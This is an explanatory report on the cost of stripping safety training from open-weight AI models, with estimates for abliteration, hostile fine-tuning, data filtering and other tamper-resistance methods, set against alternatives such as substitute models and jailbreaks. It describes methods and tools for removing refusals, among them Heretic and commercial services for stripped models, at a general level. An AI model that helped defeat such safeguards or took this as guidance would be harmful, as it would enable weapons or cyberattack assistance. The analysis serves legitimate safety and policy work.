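# What it costs to strip safeguards from an open-weight AI model, compared with getting a model that never had them

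## What is being compared, and why does the cheapest route matter?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Some developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Someone who wants that help can download the model and try to strip out the safeguards, or use another model that never had them. How much protection the safeguards give depends on what both options cost. Most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with the tools people already have, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI.

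### Weights, training, and the filters that stay behind

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a program that combines them with the user's text to produce a reply. The weights start out random and are set during pretraining. A training program has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right prediction more likely. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, and models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model continues text competently but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse them.

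Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in the same way as the original training, but on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples in which a harmful request gets a refusal. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model toward different behavior. This is the most common form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal activations to defeat a safeguard. It takes far less training than the original did. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 550 billion tokens and then attacked them with about 305 million, roughly one part in 1,800. That attack was longer than any they found in earlier work.

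A company that hosts a model on its own servers has another layer of protection outside the weights. Separate programs scan what users type and what the model produces, and staff can look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. If the model turns out badly, the company can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with an April 2025 update of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. All of this depends on the user's text passing through the company's machines. When the company publishes the weights, the model runs on the user's machine, and the user decides which other programs run beside it. A developer can include a filter with the model, but the user can remove it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came with a filter that replaced offensive pictures with a blank, and Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) report in *Self-Destructing Models* that a Reddit user posted a tutorial on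 removing it "in 5 seconds". Such filters still have some use against accidents and unsophisticated users, as Tse and colleagues note, but the only protection against a determined attacker is what the developer trained into the weights or kept out of them. The developer also can't take a release back, since copies stay wherever people have saved them.

### Three kinds of safeguard

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but doesn't remove its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning revives them. This is consistent with how a small number of training examples can undo a model's safety training in practice. Tse and colleagues add that attackers can easily get these examples.

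Other post-training methods target the knowledge itself. Researchers often call this unlearning, although suppression is the better word for most of it. In circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, the developer trains the model so that text on a hazardous subject produces internal activations unrelated to the ones it used to produce, while activations on harmless text stay the same. The aim is a model that cannot use what it knows, whether or not it would refuse. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) makes the same distinction between restricting knowledge and refusing requests, and adds a round of training intended to make either safeguard harder to remove.

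How well suppression holds seems to depend on who tests it. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attack the same defences, the best last several hundred training steps. Each step processes a batch of examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

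In pretraining data filtering, the developer leaves hazardous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues screened documents for terms linked to dangerous biology, in some versions had a small classifier recheck the flagged ones, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on biology text, more than ten times as many as the post-training methods withstood. Undoing refusal training gives an attacker access to knowledge the model already has, but a filtered model has little of that knowledge, so the attacker has to teach it the subject.

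That result is limited because the models were small and the tests used multiple-choice and similar questions about fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Filtering also appears to work for knowledge but not for propensities, since a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but hardly any to be abusive or comply with a bad request. Casper and colleagues mention one attempt at filtering, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, that its testers found ineffective. A filtered model can also still use hazardous information if the user supplies it, say from a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person who can find the paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That answer may be too hasty. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and if the same is true of models, a filtered model with a search engine would still be worse than a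 knowledgeable one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

### The attacker's routes

An attacker who wants help that a safeguarded open model would block has at least six ways to get it.

1. Tamper with that model, or download a copy that somebody else has already stripped.
2. Use a different open model of similar strength with few safeguards or none. Some developers publish base models, which have had no refusal training in the first place.
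3. Use an older, smaller or more specialised model, provided it is good enough for the purpose. Biological AI models, which developers train on genomes or proteins instead of ordinary text, belong here.
4. Jailbreak a hosted closed model, which means getting past its safeguards through the requests alone, without touching the weights.
5. Obtain weights that the developer never meant to publish. Meta released its first Llama model only to people who agreed to its terms, and the weights soon turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.
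6. Train a model from scratch and leave the safeguards out.

Henderson and colleagues set an early target for tamper-resistant safeguards, which take much more work to remove. Adapting the model to a harmful task should cost so much that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". This compares the first route with the sixth, training a capable model from nothing, which is normally very expensive. That is an odd comparison if any of the four routes in between is available. Henderson and colleagues make the relevant point when they discuss restricted access, noting that malicious actors can turn to an equally capable model if one is openly available. A safeguard could therefore meet the target in full while an attacker needs only an afternoon to download another model. The target can also be stricter than necessary, because a safeguard only has to make tampering more expensive than the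 next cheapest route to push an attacker away from it.

### The minimum-cost rule

Computer security has had a standard way of reasoning about this since the 1990s. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) draws the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of reaching it as branches. The goal costs as much as the cheapest branch if the branches are alternatives, or the sum of the branches if they are steps the attacker must all complete. The six routes above are alternatives, so the cheapest one sets the cost.

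Let $q$ be the attacker's capability threshold, the least capable model that would still serve the purpose. Let $k_r$ be the capability that route $r$ delivers and $c_r$ everything the attacker spends on it. The attacker then pays

$$C(q) = \min_{r \,:\, k_r \ge q} c_r$$

which is the lowest cost among the routes that reach $q$. The winner is the cheapest adequate route. With invented prices:

- Before the safeguard: tampering costs \$100 and the best substitute \$300, so the attacker pays \$100.
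- After the safeguard: tampering costs \$10,000 and the substitute still \$300, so the attacker pays \$300.

The developer has made tampering a hundred times more expensive and the attacker's bill three times larger. In general, if tampering costs $c_t$, the cheapest other adequate route costs $c_a$, and a safeguard adds $\Delta$ to the cost of tampering, then the attacker's bill rises by

$$\min\bigl(\Delta,\ \max(0,\ c_a - c_t)\bigr)$$

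and no further, however large $\Delta$ becomes. If the substitute was already the cheaper route, the bill does not rise at all. Schneier's own example has this shape. The cheapest way into a safe, for burglars without special equipment, is a \$20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. The owner pays that person better, which pushes the bribe up to \$80,000. The burglars' cost goes up only to \$60,000, because at that price another method (Schneier presumes hired thugs) takes over.

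A safeguard can also matter by leaving the attacker with a worse model. If the blocked model was well above $q$ and the substitute only just reaches it, the attacker still has an adequate model, but its help is slower or less reliable. The formula does not account for this difference. If every route to $q$ now costs more than the attacker has, the attacker must give up or settle for less capability than the plan called for. A safeguard therefore does some good against a particular attacker if it raises the minimum cost or leaves that attacker with a worse model, and otherwise it does none.

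Holding $q$ fixed makes the comparison fair. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding and fixing software flaws, similarly argues for comparing open and closed models for that work by total cost at a fixed quality target, because a cheaper model that makes more errors can raise costs elsewhere in the pipeline.

The rule assumes an attacker who knows the routes and their prices, but real people often use whatever tool they already have. It also covers only the model. A harmful project usually needs materials, equipment and people as well. Because the attacker needs all of these, their costs add up, and a few hundred dollars more for the model may be a trivial part of the total.

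### What goes into a cost

Researchers usually report the cost of an attack as the compute it uses, measured in training steps, tokens or hours on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs these models. Compute is easy to measure, but it is often the smallest part of the total cost. Casper and colleagues think that even attacks of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

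Unlike compute, skill mostly has to be acquired only once. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run a few thousand more at very small extra cost. A safeguard that withstands ten times as many steps is therefore far less than ten times as expensive to beat. For someone who cannot run the first step, the price of compute is almost no guide to how hard the attack is. The largest open models also take substantial hardware and engineering just to run.

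Data can cost an attacker more than computing time. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs, using ready-made biology text from WMDP, a research collection of proxies for hazardous knowledge. WMDP's makers reported spending over \$200,000 on their datasets and tests, of which that text was only a part. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that an attacker's own collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert time, and predicts that data will become a key bottleneck. Casper and colleagues, whose paper has the same lead authors, call the size of that bottleneck unclear. The obstacle mainly concerns models trained on filtered data, because removing refusals takes very little data.

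The last items on the list are time, the risk of detection and lost quality. Detection is less likely on the open routes, because no one monitors a model on a private machine, whereas a hosted model's provider can log and report requests. Schneier stresses that attackers differ in how much risk they will accept, as well as in money and skill, so the cheapest branch of the same tree can differ between a graduate student and a criminal gang. Lost quality enters the formula in two places. Tampering may lower a model's quality below $q$, which rules out the route, or it may leave damage that the attacker has to pay to repair.

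Each of these costs falls on a particular attacker, but others can avoid the cost of tampering by using a copy that someone else has already stripped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and treats highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. But a professional team can strip a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run directly, as Tse and colleagues describe. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Once a good stripped copy of a given model is public, anyone who can find it faces only the cost of a download. For most attackers, the cost that matters is therefore what the first capable person willing to share the result must spend on removing the safeguards.

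## How much does it cost to remove ordinary safety training from an open model?

The first person to remove the refusals from a model of around 30 billion parameters now needs one rented GPU for between twenty minutes and an hour and a half. The rental costs a few dollars, and free software automates most of the process. Removing refusals from the largest open models costs more, mainly because their weights fill at least one whole server, but there is little evidence on those costs. The best published case at the trillion-parameter scale comes from one security company, and there seem to be no independent cost figures for the biggest releases of 2026.

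### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so only the tendency to refuse has to be removed, and that tendency is fairly simple inside the model. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, recounts a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in 13 chat models depended largely on a single pattern in the internal activations. When they removed the pattern, most other behaviour survived. Later researchers have found more than one such pattern and disagree about how much the extra ones matter. The 2024 finding led to abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse, without retraining it. The edit needs only a few hundred short prompts, and suitable sets are already public.

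Removing safety training was inexpensive even before abliteration. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card, which cut its refusal rate to about one percent, as Adam Hadley notes in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). This required knowing how to set up a training run, but the skill needed has since fallen even more than the price.

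### What automated tools have changed

Noam Schwartz runs Alice, a company that tests the safety of AI models for their developers. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR story, he says that removing safety training used to take a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and now takes an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400. Alice has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, and a laptop at that price can only handle small models. But he seems to be right that removal no longer takes an expert, because the best-known tool, a free program called Heretic, automates abliteration, including the trial and error that an expert would otherwise do by hand.

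The Financial Times tried Heretic in a series of tests with Alice in May 2026, and the Irish Times published the newspaper's account as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes "without any specialist hardware", and the altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had declined. This is good evidence that the process takes little skill, since a newspaper could do it, but weaker evidence that it takes little compute. The published Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 GB in the usual 16-bit format, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The testers may have used a compressed copy or a rented machine, but the article doesn't include that detail, or a refusal rate or quality score for the altered model.

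Heretic's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google did not dispute the claim, calling abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models", and the timing is plausible given what others have measured. The project's figures warrant some caution, though. Its page for a stripped version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B reports no refusals on 100 test prompts, but when Young ran the same method twice with the same default settings, the edited models still refused 59 and 63 of the 100.

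### The price for models of up to 32 billion parameters

Young's study has the most careful measurements so far. He took an older and a newer release from each of five model lines and edited each of the ten models with four or five methods. He gave the models 972 harmful prompts before and after editing, and had an automatic judge label each answer as a refusal or not. For the eight models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, searching for a good edit on a single H200 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory) took a median of 18 minutes with the simpler methods and 81 minutes with the most elaborate one.

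Rental prices vary, but at \$4 an hour for an H200, the simpler search would cost \$1.20 and the longer one \$5.40. Both took longer than the journalists' ten minutes, probably because each of Young's searches tried 100 candidate edits.

The table shows the share of harmful prompts each model refused before editing and after the most effective method Young tried on it.

| Model line | Older release, before and after | Newer release, before and after |
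|---|---|---|
| Qwen (27–32 billion parameters) | 76.8% → 3.9% | 89.9% → 14.0% |
| Gemma (27–31 billion) | 88.3% → 26.6% | 89.3% → 0.6% |
| OLMo (32 billion) | 83.2% → 3.6% | 84.1% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small (22–24 billion) | 55.7% → 3.7% | 73.6% → 4.0% |
| Qwen (4–7 billion) | 72.1% → 4.7% | 88.5% → 18.0% |

The newer release kept more of its refusals in four of the five lines, but most of the differences are too small to show that developers are getting better at preventing removal. When Young repeated the search on the two smallest models with a different random starting point, the refusal rate moved by a median of 9 points and in one case by 25. He concludes that removal has not become uniformly harder, and that any change depends on the model and the method.

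The table also understates how far an attacker can reduce refusals. Young tested some stripped versions that other people had published, and the newer large Qwen model refused only 1.4% of the prompts, while the newer OLMo refused 0.7%.

Some edits fail. One method left the newer Gemma model refusing as often as before, while another cut its refusal rate to 0.6%. A developer who had tested only the first method would have concluded that the model was robust. An attacker whose edit fails loses a dollar or two and can try another method. Running all four methods on one model takes a little over two hours at Young's median times, or about $9 at the assumed rate. Checking the results takes more computing time, but the total is still far below the $200 figure from 2023.

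### Trillion-parameter models

Refusals don't seem to be any harder to remove from larger models. In early 2025, *Illusory Safety* reported that larger and more capable models can be even more vulnerable to some fine-tuning attacks. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tested 24 open models with 0.6 billion to one trillion parameters and found that susceptibility to abliteration varied from model to model but did not depend on size. They work for Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model to help with authorised hacking exercises.

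The largest was Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The team tried to remove only refusals of cybersecurity requests. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 7% on the team's own test prompts, but only from 88% to 51% on prompts from public benchmarks, so the first result probably overstates the effect. The project used about 600 GPU-hours on a server with eight H200s. At \$4 per GPU-hour, that is \$2,400, or an average of \$100 a model, though the biggest models must have cost much more than that. Two of the models, Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7, hardly changed, but the comparison used the same recipe for every model, and an attacker targeting one model would adapt the recipe to it.

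For the large 2026 open models Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5, no independent evaluation appears to report the money, time and lost performance involved in removing safety training. Hadley, who directs the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, writes that he knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published an attempt to remove the model's safeguards. He says it is "not publicly known" whether the newest models resist removal.

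Evaluators have measured things other than the cost of removing safety training. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to an assessment on the website of NIST, the US standards agency. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that getting past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 150 minutes, but that is the time for a jailbreak, not the cost of removing the safeguards.

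It is easier to work out what hardware these models need:

- The weights of Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model in Young's study, take up 9.3 GB and fit on a good gaming card.
- A 32-billion-parameter model takes about 65 GB and fits on one H200.
- Kimi K2 ran on eight H200s, with 1.1 terabytes of memory between them. For its successor Kimi K2.5, NVIDIA lists the H200 and the older H100, both data-centre chips, as the supported hardware.
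- Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its official weights use a four-bit format, as Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, notes, which works out at about 1.4 terabytes. One server with eight H200s can't hold that, so a user needs a second.

At the assumed rate, eight H200s cost $32 an hour, or nearly \$770 a day, so anyone who uses a model of this size for more than a few days will probably spend more on running it than on removing its safeguards. These running costs don't count as a cost of tampering, because an attacker would pay the same to run an equally large open model without safeguards. A smaller model would cost less to run, which is a reason to choose one if it is good enough.

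Hadley calls a model's size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because size stops mattering once somebody with servers sells access to a stripped model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that this has already begun with GLM-5.3, a later model in the line that resisted Hadetskyi and colleagues' recipe.

### Is a stripped model as capable as the original?

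Models stripped of their safety training perform nearly as well as the originals on standard tests. Young ran 42 edited models through five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and writing code. The average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. The edited models also became less likely to refuse harmless requests, which most users would count as an improvement. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes a smaller check on six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The largest loss was 2.1 points, and four of the six models scored slightly higher after the edit. For the 24 models that Hadetskyi and colleagues edited, including Kimi K2, the largest loss on MMLU was 2.8 points.

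MMLU is a fairly forgiving test because the model only has to pick a letter. Arithmetic word problems are more sensitive to damage, as *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) points out, because an early mistake spoils the final answer. Programming may be sensitive too. One of Young's edited OLMo models lost 13 points on a coding test. In his side experiment on the newer Gemma model, a more thorough version of one method removed more refusals but lowered scores by 21 points on average and by 53 on one coding test. That loss was avoidable, since a different method had removed nearly all of the model's refusals without serious damage. But an attacker has to test for capability as well as refusals to know which edit to keep.

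Fine-tuning can do the same kind of damage. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, some with extra defences. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a harder version of MMLU by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one such attack raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A harmfulness score doesn't mean much without a capability score, because when they dropped the limit on lost capability, some models scored as very harmful but had become so much weaker that they might be of little practical use.

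Removing a model's refusals does not give it new skills. Young cites an earlier experiment in which abliteration raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In his own study, a second automatic judge classed about three quarters of the non-refusals as harmful.

Benchmarks can miss subtler changes. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had original and stripped versions of two models make 21,600 predictions about whether a share price would rise or fall, a task that neither version refuses. The stripped versions predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points in one model and 7 in the other, and used fewer words expressing doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. They followed the required format about as well as the originals. These results may not carry over to laboratory work, which is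 very different from predicting share prices, but a stripped model could give more optimistic advice than the original.

The larger gap is in what researchers have tested. Young switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models use on hard problems, and his benchmarks consist of short tasks. An attacker might want help with a project that takes weeks, where small losses of accuracy at each step could add up. That attacker would have to find out how much the edit had weakened the model, and there is almost no published evidence on this for the largest models.

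## How much do defenders spend for each unit of work they impose on attackers?

Removing refusals costs a few dollars because the model still has the knowledge it was refusing to share. Other safeguards suppress that knowledge or stop the model from learning it, which should force an attacker to do more training. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of filtered pretraining data, gives the fullest account of how much work this takes on each side. The defenders' filter took 15 to 21 times as much computation as the longest attack on the filtered models. That attack failed, so the filter imposes more work on attackers than the ratio reflects, but nobody knows how much more. It would have cost only about $136 in rented computing time, and an attacker choosing between models would care more about that price than about the ratio.

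### Two ratios

Let $D$ be the computation a defender spends on a safeguard, $R$ the recovery compute (what an attacker uses to restore the blocked capability) and $P$ the computation that went into pretraining. Then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{D}{R}, \qquad \text{recovery share} = \frac{R}{P}$$

The compute ratio is the compute a defender uses for each unit of work imposed on the attacker. The recovery share is the attacker's work as a fraction of the original training run. Defenders want a low compute ratio and a high recovery share.

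The compute ratio depends heavily on what $D$ includes. A developer who is about to train a model will do the pretraining anyway, so $D$ includes only the compute for filtering. If the model already exists, the developer has to train it again on filtered data, so $D$ is roughly the whole of $P$ and the compute ratio is the reciprocal of the recovery share.

A developer can use the compute ratio to plan a budget, but attackers don't spend any of $D$. If somebody found a way to filter text with a tenth of the compute, the ratio would fall tenfold and attackers would be no better or worse off. The recovery share is more relevant to attackers. It compares what an attacker spends on recovery with what they would spend on training a new model, which is the most they could sensibly spend on recovery. A share near zero means that the safeguard hardly slows down anyone who can train a model. Henderson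 and colleagues aim for a share near one, where the attacker would rather start from scratch.

An attacker has to compare the dollar cost of recovery with the price of the cheapest alternative that would meet their needs. The recovery share alone doesn't determine that choice, because one percent of the training cost may be a few hundred dollars for a small run and millions for the largest.

Researchers usually consider a capability restored, and stop the attack, when the attacked model matches an unprotected version of itself. An attacker who needs less capability can stop sooner and spend less.

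### The arithmetic of *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues give unusually complete figures for both sides. They count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six of these per parameter for every token. The team measured about 8.3 on its own cluster, mainly because its software repeated some calculations to save memory. For a model of 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, that gives

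$$8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.50 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This took about 15,632 hours of H100 time, or roughly five days on 128 chips.

The most compute-intensive version of the filter used $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or 0.83% of the training run's compute. About two thirds of that went to running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to label and write example documents for the classifier, and less went to scanning the training text. A version that relied on the keyword list alone for most of the data used 0.61%.

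The attacker's fine-tuning run on WMDP's biology papers used 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. The team doesn't convert this into FLOP, but at 6 to 8.32 operations per parameter per token, it comes to $1.26 \times 10^{19}$ to $1.74 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The ratio of defence compute to attack compute depends on what counts as defence and how it is measured.

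| What counts as the defence | Measured in | Defender | Attacker | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of pretraining | Tokens | 550 billion | 305 million | About 1,800 |
| All of pretraining | GPU-hours | 15,632 | 34 | About 460 |
| Filtering only | GPU-hours | 2,880 | 34 | About 85 |
| Filtering only | FLOP | $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.26$–$1.74 \times 10^{19}$ | 15 to 21 |

The first two rows describe the same two training runs. Their figures differ because the pretraining cluster processed about 35 million tokens per GPU-hour and the attack only about 9 million. The H200 is no slower than the H100, so the attack was probably less efficient because it used only two chips and small batches, while the pretraining run was large and well tuned. An attacker who matched the cluster's efficiency would have needed fewer than 9 GPU-hours. A skilled attacker could therefore get closer to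 1,800 than to 460, which reflects the researchers' particular setup.

The gap between the last two rows is more surprising. The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the GPU time that pretraining took, far more than 0.83%. The first stage of the filter is a keyword search that runs on ordinary processors, so the GPUs may have been idle for much of the run. "Less than 1%" describes the computation fairly, but a developer who rents whole servers could pay much more than 1% of what pretraining cost. The developer can reuse the filtered text for later models.

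The last two rows apply to a developer planning a new model, for whom the extra cost is the filter. The first two apply to a developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data and now wants to make it resistant.

### Why these figures are only bounds

The filtered models were still resistant when the attack ended after 10,000 steps, so recovery by the same method would take more than the 34 GPU-hours used. Every ratio in the table is therefore an upper limit. Measured in tokens, the recovery share is above 1/1,800, or 0.06%. Its only firm upper limit is 1, where recovery takes as many tokens as training a new model. The experiment doesn't narrow this range further.

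The lower limit also applies only to this method and this data. O'Brien and colleagues think different attacks would likely get more out of their models, and a better attack could succeed in fewer than 34 GPU-hours.

The experiment favoured each side in a different way. It helped the attacker because the attack text included the papers used to write WMDP's test questions, which are about as relevant as training data can be. It helped the defender because the same papers supplied the filter's keywords and many of the classifier's examples, so the filter targeted exactly the subject of the test. A real attacker might be interested in something the filter's designers had not thought of.

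There was also little capability to restore. On the questions that were hardest to guess from the answers alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered one 35%, where random guessing would give 25%. In a version that hid the answer options, the scores were 36% and 24%. The team had stopped training its models once they passed 50% on the full test. The results are good evidence that filtering slows down relearning, but weaker evidence of what it would take to make a filtered model useful for a weapons project, because even the unfiltered model had so little relevant knowledge.

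### Is the attack really worth $200?

At the \$4 an hour assumed earlier for an H200, the 34 GPU-hours for this attack cost \$136. People often put the price at about \$200, which would require a rate of \$5.88 an hour, so that figure is a little high but the right order of magnitude. At \$4 an hour, the defenders' filtering run would cost about \$11,500.

The \$136 pays for one run with settings the researchers had already chosen. An attacker without those settings would have to try several. Hossain and colleagues allowed 40 trials for each combination of model and attack in the TamperBench tests, and 40 runs of this length would cost about \$5,400. In practice, many trials could be shorter, and later attackers could copy the settings that worked.

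Larger models would cost more to attack, though perhaps not enough to matter. The computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same 305 million tokens would cost about ten times as much on a 70-billion-parameter model, or roughly \$1,400. The recovery share doesn't grow with the model in the same way. If the attacker trains on $t$ tokens and the developer on $T$, then both runs use about the same computation per token, and

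$$\frac{R}{P} \approx \frac{t}{T}$$

The number of parameters cancels out. The same attack on a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1/49,000 of the original training, compared with 1/1,800 in the experiment. Training a model on more text therefore probably lowers the recovery share, unless the attacker also needs more text.

### Data, and the attack that no defence withstood

Judging from WMDP's budget of over \$200,000, O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might spend tens of thousands of dollars on training data. That would be at least a hundred times the price of the attack run, though the real figure could be much lower or higher.

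The attack text was 24,453 papers selected from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, and collecting published papers should be cheaper than paying experts to write exam questions. But WMDP is a deliberately harmless stand-in, and the details that matter for a real weapon may be scattered, unpublished or hard for a non-expert to recognise. The team also notes that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into such a dataset affects how well fine-tuning on it works.

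Filtering was also the only tested safeguard that made the attacker find relevant data. When the team fine-tuned its models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores didn't change, but the protection from circuit breaking, which only suppresses knowledge, quickly disappeared. The data needed to restore suppressed knowledge can therefore be free.

The team's last attack combined fine-tuning with supplying the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not. After fine-tuning, every model did well with the abstract, including those with both safeguards. An attacker who only needs a model to work from documents may therefore spend much less than one who needs it to know the subject. This may not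 help the attacker much, because the team designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. The result mainly shows that fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking even when the developer has also filtered the data.

### Resistance through more training: TAR, UNDO and SGTM

TAR, from the 2024 paper *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, is the best-known attempt to make a finished model resistant to tampering. At each step, the developer simulates a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy becomes, and adjusts the original to make the next attack less effective. A second objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

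The simulated attacks make TAR computationally intensive. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own TAR models in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, using 750 steps that each contained 4 to 16 simulated attack steps, for a total of 3,000 to 12,000 attack steps. If TAR withstands no more than the several hundred steps that the best such defences withstand in outside tests, the defender simulates many more attack steps than the attacker has to take. This is still very little computation compared with pretraining, but it also adds very little to the attacker's work. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate.

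UNDO, a method by Lee and colleagues, trains a new model. The developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge in an existing model, then trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs, a process called distillation. The first model's weights may still contain the suppressed knowledge, but if it doesn't show in the outputs, the second model can't learn it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe UNDO as pretraining from scratch by distillation and say it can match a model trained only on harmless data. However, it requires something close to another pretraining run from the defender. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that it was tested only on models of up to 500 million parameters and against attacks of up to 500 steps.

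SGTM, Anthropic's method for localising knowledge, works during the original pretraining. The developer lets the model train on hazardous text but steers what it learns into a designated part of the network, which the developer can later remove. Most of the defender's cost is therefore inside a training run that had to happen anyway. The method is attractive because it may tolerate labelling mistakes that would let a model learn hazardous material under filtering. Once the model has begun to separate hazardous knowledge from the rest, it might, in principle, store the contents of an unlabelled hazardous document in the removable part.

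Rathi and Radford flipped some of their filter's labels at random and found that even a small rise in the labelling error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, but this also removes more harmless text and makes the model somewhat worse at everything.

### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford reported the largest number in this field, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. They filtered individual tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. The slowdown does not measure how much more expensive an attack becomes.

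The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In the weaker of two versions, the model could read the marked tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the stronger version, the researchers replaced each marked token with a blank, so the model could neither read it nor learn to predict it.

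To measure the effect, they took a filtered model trained with computation $C_f$ and recorded how well it predicted medical text. They then estimated $C_b$, the computation at which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

$$\frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

With token removal, the largest model's grasp of medicine was so poor that a developer could match it by giving an unfiltered model less than 1/7,000 of the training. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

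Both quantities in that fraction are pretraining costs, and neither involves an attacker. The slowdown is large because models learn medicine very poorly from filtered text. An attacker would instead train on medical text, starting from a model that already handles ordinary language and biology.

In a separate experiment for that case, the researchers fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they included RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards random values. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model. The model with the weaker form of token filtering needed 3 times as many, and the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

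Token removal is more than 200 times as strong as document filtering by the training measure and about 9 times as strong by the attack measure. Even the smaller figure is a real improvement, and it is probably the best reason to prefer token filtering. But 13 times a very small attack cost may still be small.

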